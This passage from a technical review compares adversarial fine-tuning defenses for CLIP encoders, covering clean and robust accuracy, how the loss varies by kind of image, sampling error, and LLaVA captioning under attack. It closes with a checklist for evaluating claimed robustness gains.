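| QT-AFT | 60.05 | 69.05 | 45.46 | 33.35 | 45.36 | 21.64 |
| AGFT | 58.68 | 67.37 | 51.15 | 36.25 | 46.78 | 28.82 |
| TRAG | 62.95 | 70.78 | 55.39 | 39.08 | 49.54 | 29.54 |

Moving FARE from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 raises clean accuracy by 12.0 points and robust accuracy by 15.7. These gains are larger than the difference between the best and worst methods on ViT-B/32. With ViT-L/14, FARE is even more accurate on clean images than undefended ViT-B/32. PMG-AFT is more robust than FARE with ViT-B/32 and ResNet-101 but less robust with ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, so the ranking of the methods also depends on the encoder.

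When Cui and colleagues replaced ImageNet with the web captions of CC3M as fine-tuning data, PMG-AFT's results for ViT-B/16 hardly changed, at 55.51% clean and 32.46% robust accuracy. TGA-ZSR gained 3.4 points of clean accuracy and lost 5.6 points of robust accuracy. Xing and colleagues found AdvFLYP more robust than PMG-AFT, but in their experiments only AdvFLYP had trained on web captions. When both methods trained on CC3M, AdvFLYP was 3.5 points less robust than PMG-AFT.

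An accuracy near 25% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.4 points from sampling alone. Averaging over 16 datasets reduces this to about 0.3. Waseda and colleagues report using 1,000 images per dataset for their AutoAttack experiments. But in the ViT-B/16 experiments, all 18 clean and robust accuracies on textures for QT-AFT and its variants are multiples of 1/96, rounded to one decimal place, while those for TeCoA and FARE aren't. These QT-AFT figures therefore probably come from only 96 images.

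The small sample undermines one of their findings about language. Removing the nouns from the captions raised robust accuracy on textures from 14.6% to 20.8%, which they attribute to texture names being adjectives, but the difference is only six of 96 images.

### Where clean accuracy falls

The loss in clean accuracy varies widely by kind of image, which the average doesn't show. The next table groups Cui's results for ViT-B/32 by kind of image and subtracts each method's clean accuracy from undefended CLIP's, in percentage points. The general objects group contains the two Caltech datasets, the two CIFAR datasets and STL-10. The fine-grained group contains the datasets of aircraft, flowers, food, pets and cars.

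| Kind of image | TeCoA, 1/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 1/255 | FARE, 4/255 | TRAG, 1/255 | TRAG, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 6.0 | 24.2 | 0.5 | 14.1 | −1.1 | 5.5 |
| Fine-grained classes | 14.5 | 37.1 | 4.0 | 22.1 | 6.1 | 18.9 |
| Textures | 6.4 | 16.4 | 3.4 | 13.4 | 2.9 | 9.2 |
| Satellite images | 22.0 | 24.6 | 24.7 | 26.2 | 15.9 | 22.9 |

At 1/255, FARE loses almost no accuracy on general objects, and TRAG is slightly more accurate than CLIP. Every method loses more accuracy on fine-grained classes, as one would expect if training removes fine detail.

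A lower budget limits the loss on most kinds of image but hardly helps FARE on satellite images. There, FARE loses 24.7 points at the smallest budget and only 1.5 more when the budget quadruples. At 4/255 it scores 17.5% on ten classes, where random guessing would score 10%, so its score has little room to fall further.

The size of this loss is uncertain, though. At 1/255, Xing and colleagues measured a loss of 9.6 points for FARE on the same dataset, with a different prompt and a lower starting accuracy. Results on satellite images can also vary between training runs. For QT-AFT at 2/255, the standard deviation over five runs was 2.9 points.

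Attacks do the most damage to fine-grained classes. At a perturbation size of 2/255, FARE keeps 79% of its correct predictions on STL-10, 54% on pets and 19% on cars.

### What robust accuracy leaves out

Robust accuracy includes correct predictions on images that the original CLIP misclassified, so it combines what a model kept from CLIP with what it learned in fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues therefore also measured retention, the share of CLIP's correct predictions on clean images that a fine-tuned model still gets right under attack. At 2/255, retention over the 15 unseen datasets was 46.3% for TRAG, 42.6% for PMG-AFT, 39.7% for FARE and 34.5% for TeCoA.

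An encoder's robustness as a classifier can also be a poor guide to how it will work inside a larger system. With ViT-L/14, AGFT is a more robust classifier than FARE. Cui and colleagues put both encoders into LLaVA and scored its captions for 500 COCO photographs in each test.

| Encoder | Classification, 2/255 | LLaVA captions, clean | LLaVA captions, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 39.99% | 101.9 | 40.4 |
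| PMG-AFT | 43.40% | 93.1 | 35.8 |
| FARE | 45.03% | 115.7 | 70.1 |
| AGFT | 46.78% | 102.9 | 38.4 |
| TRAG | 49.54% | 116.2 | 73.5 |

Under attack, AGFT's captions score barely half as high as FARE's and slightly lower than TeCoA's. AGFT and PMG-AFT preserve probabilities over class names, which LLaVA doesn't use, while FARE and TRAG keep the image embedding near its original position.

TRAG's loss, like TeCoA's, constrains only the direction of an embedding, not its length, yet LLaVA captions clean images as well with TRAG as with FARE. LLaVA's poor captions with TeCoA therefore probably come more from changes in the embeddings' directions than from changes in their lengths.

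### Checking a claimed improvement

These checks catch most of the problems in the published comparisons:

1. Measure the clean loss from the undefended model in the same paper, leaving out the dataset used for fine-tuning.
2. Compare each baseline with its results in other papers. If TeCoA trails FARE in robustness on ImageNet itself, its training recipe is probably too weak.
3. Look for models with similar clean accuracy before comparing their robustness. A gain on one measure and a loss on the other may only reflect a different training budget.
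4. Make sure that the attack targeted the defended model, including any correction at test time, and not undefended CLIP.
5. Be suspicious if accuracy rises with the attack budget, or if AutoAttack lowers it much further than PGD does.
6. Check whether the lead survives without PCAM, and whether it comes from many datasets or just two or three.
7. Compare the lead with the sampling error, especially if the test used 1,000 images per dataset or fewer.
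8. For an encoder meant for a system such as LLaVA, look for an attack on that whole system.
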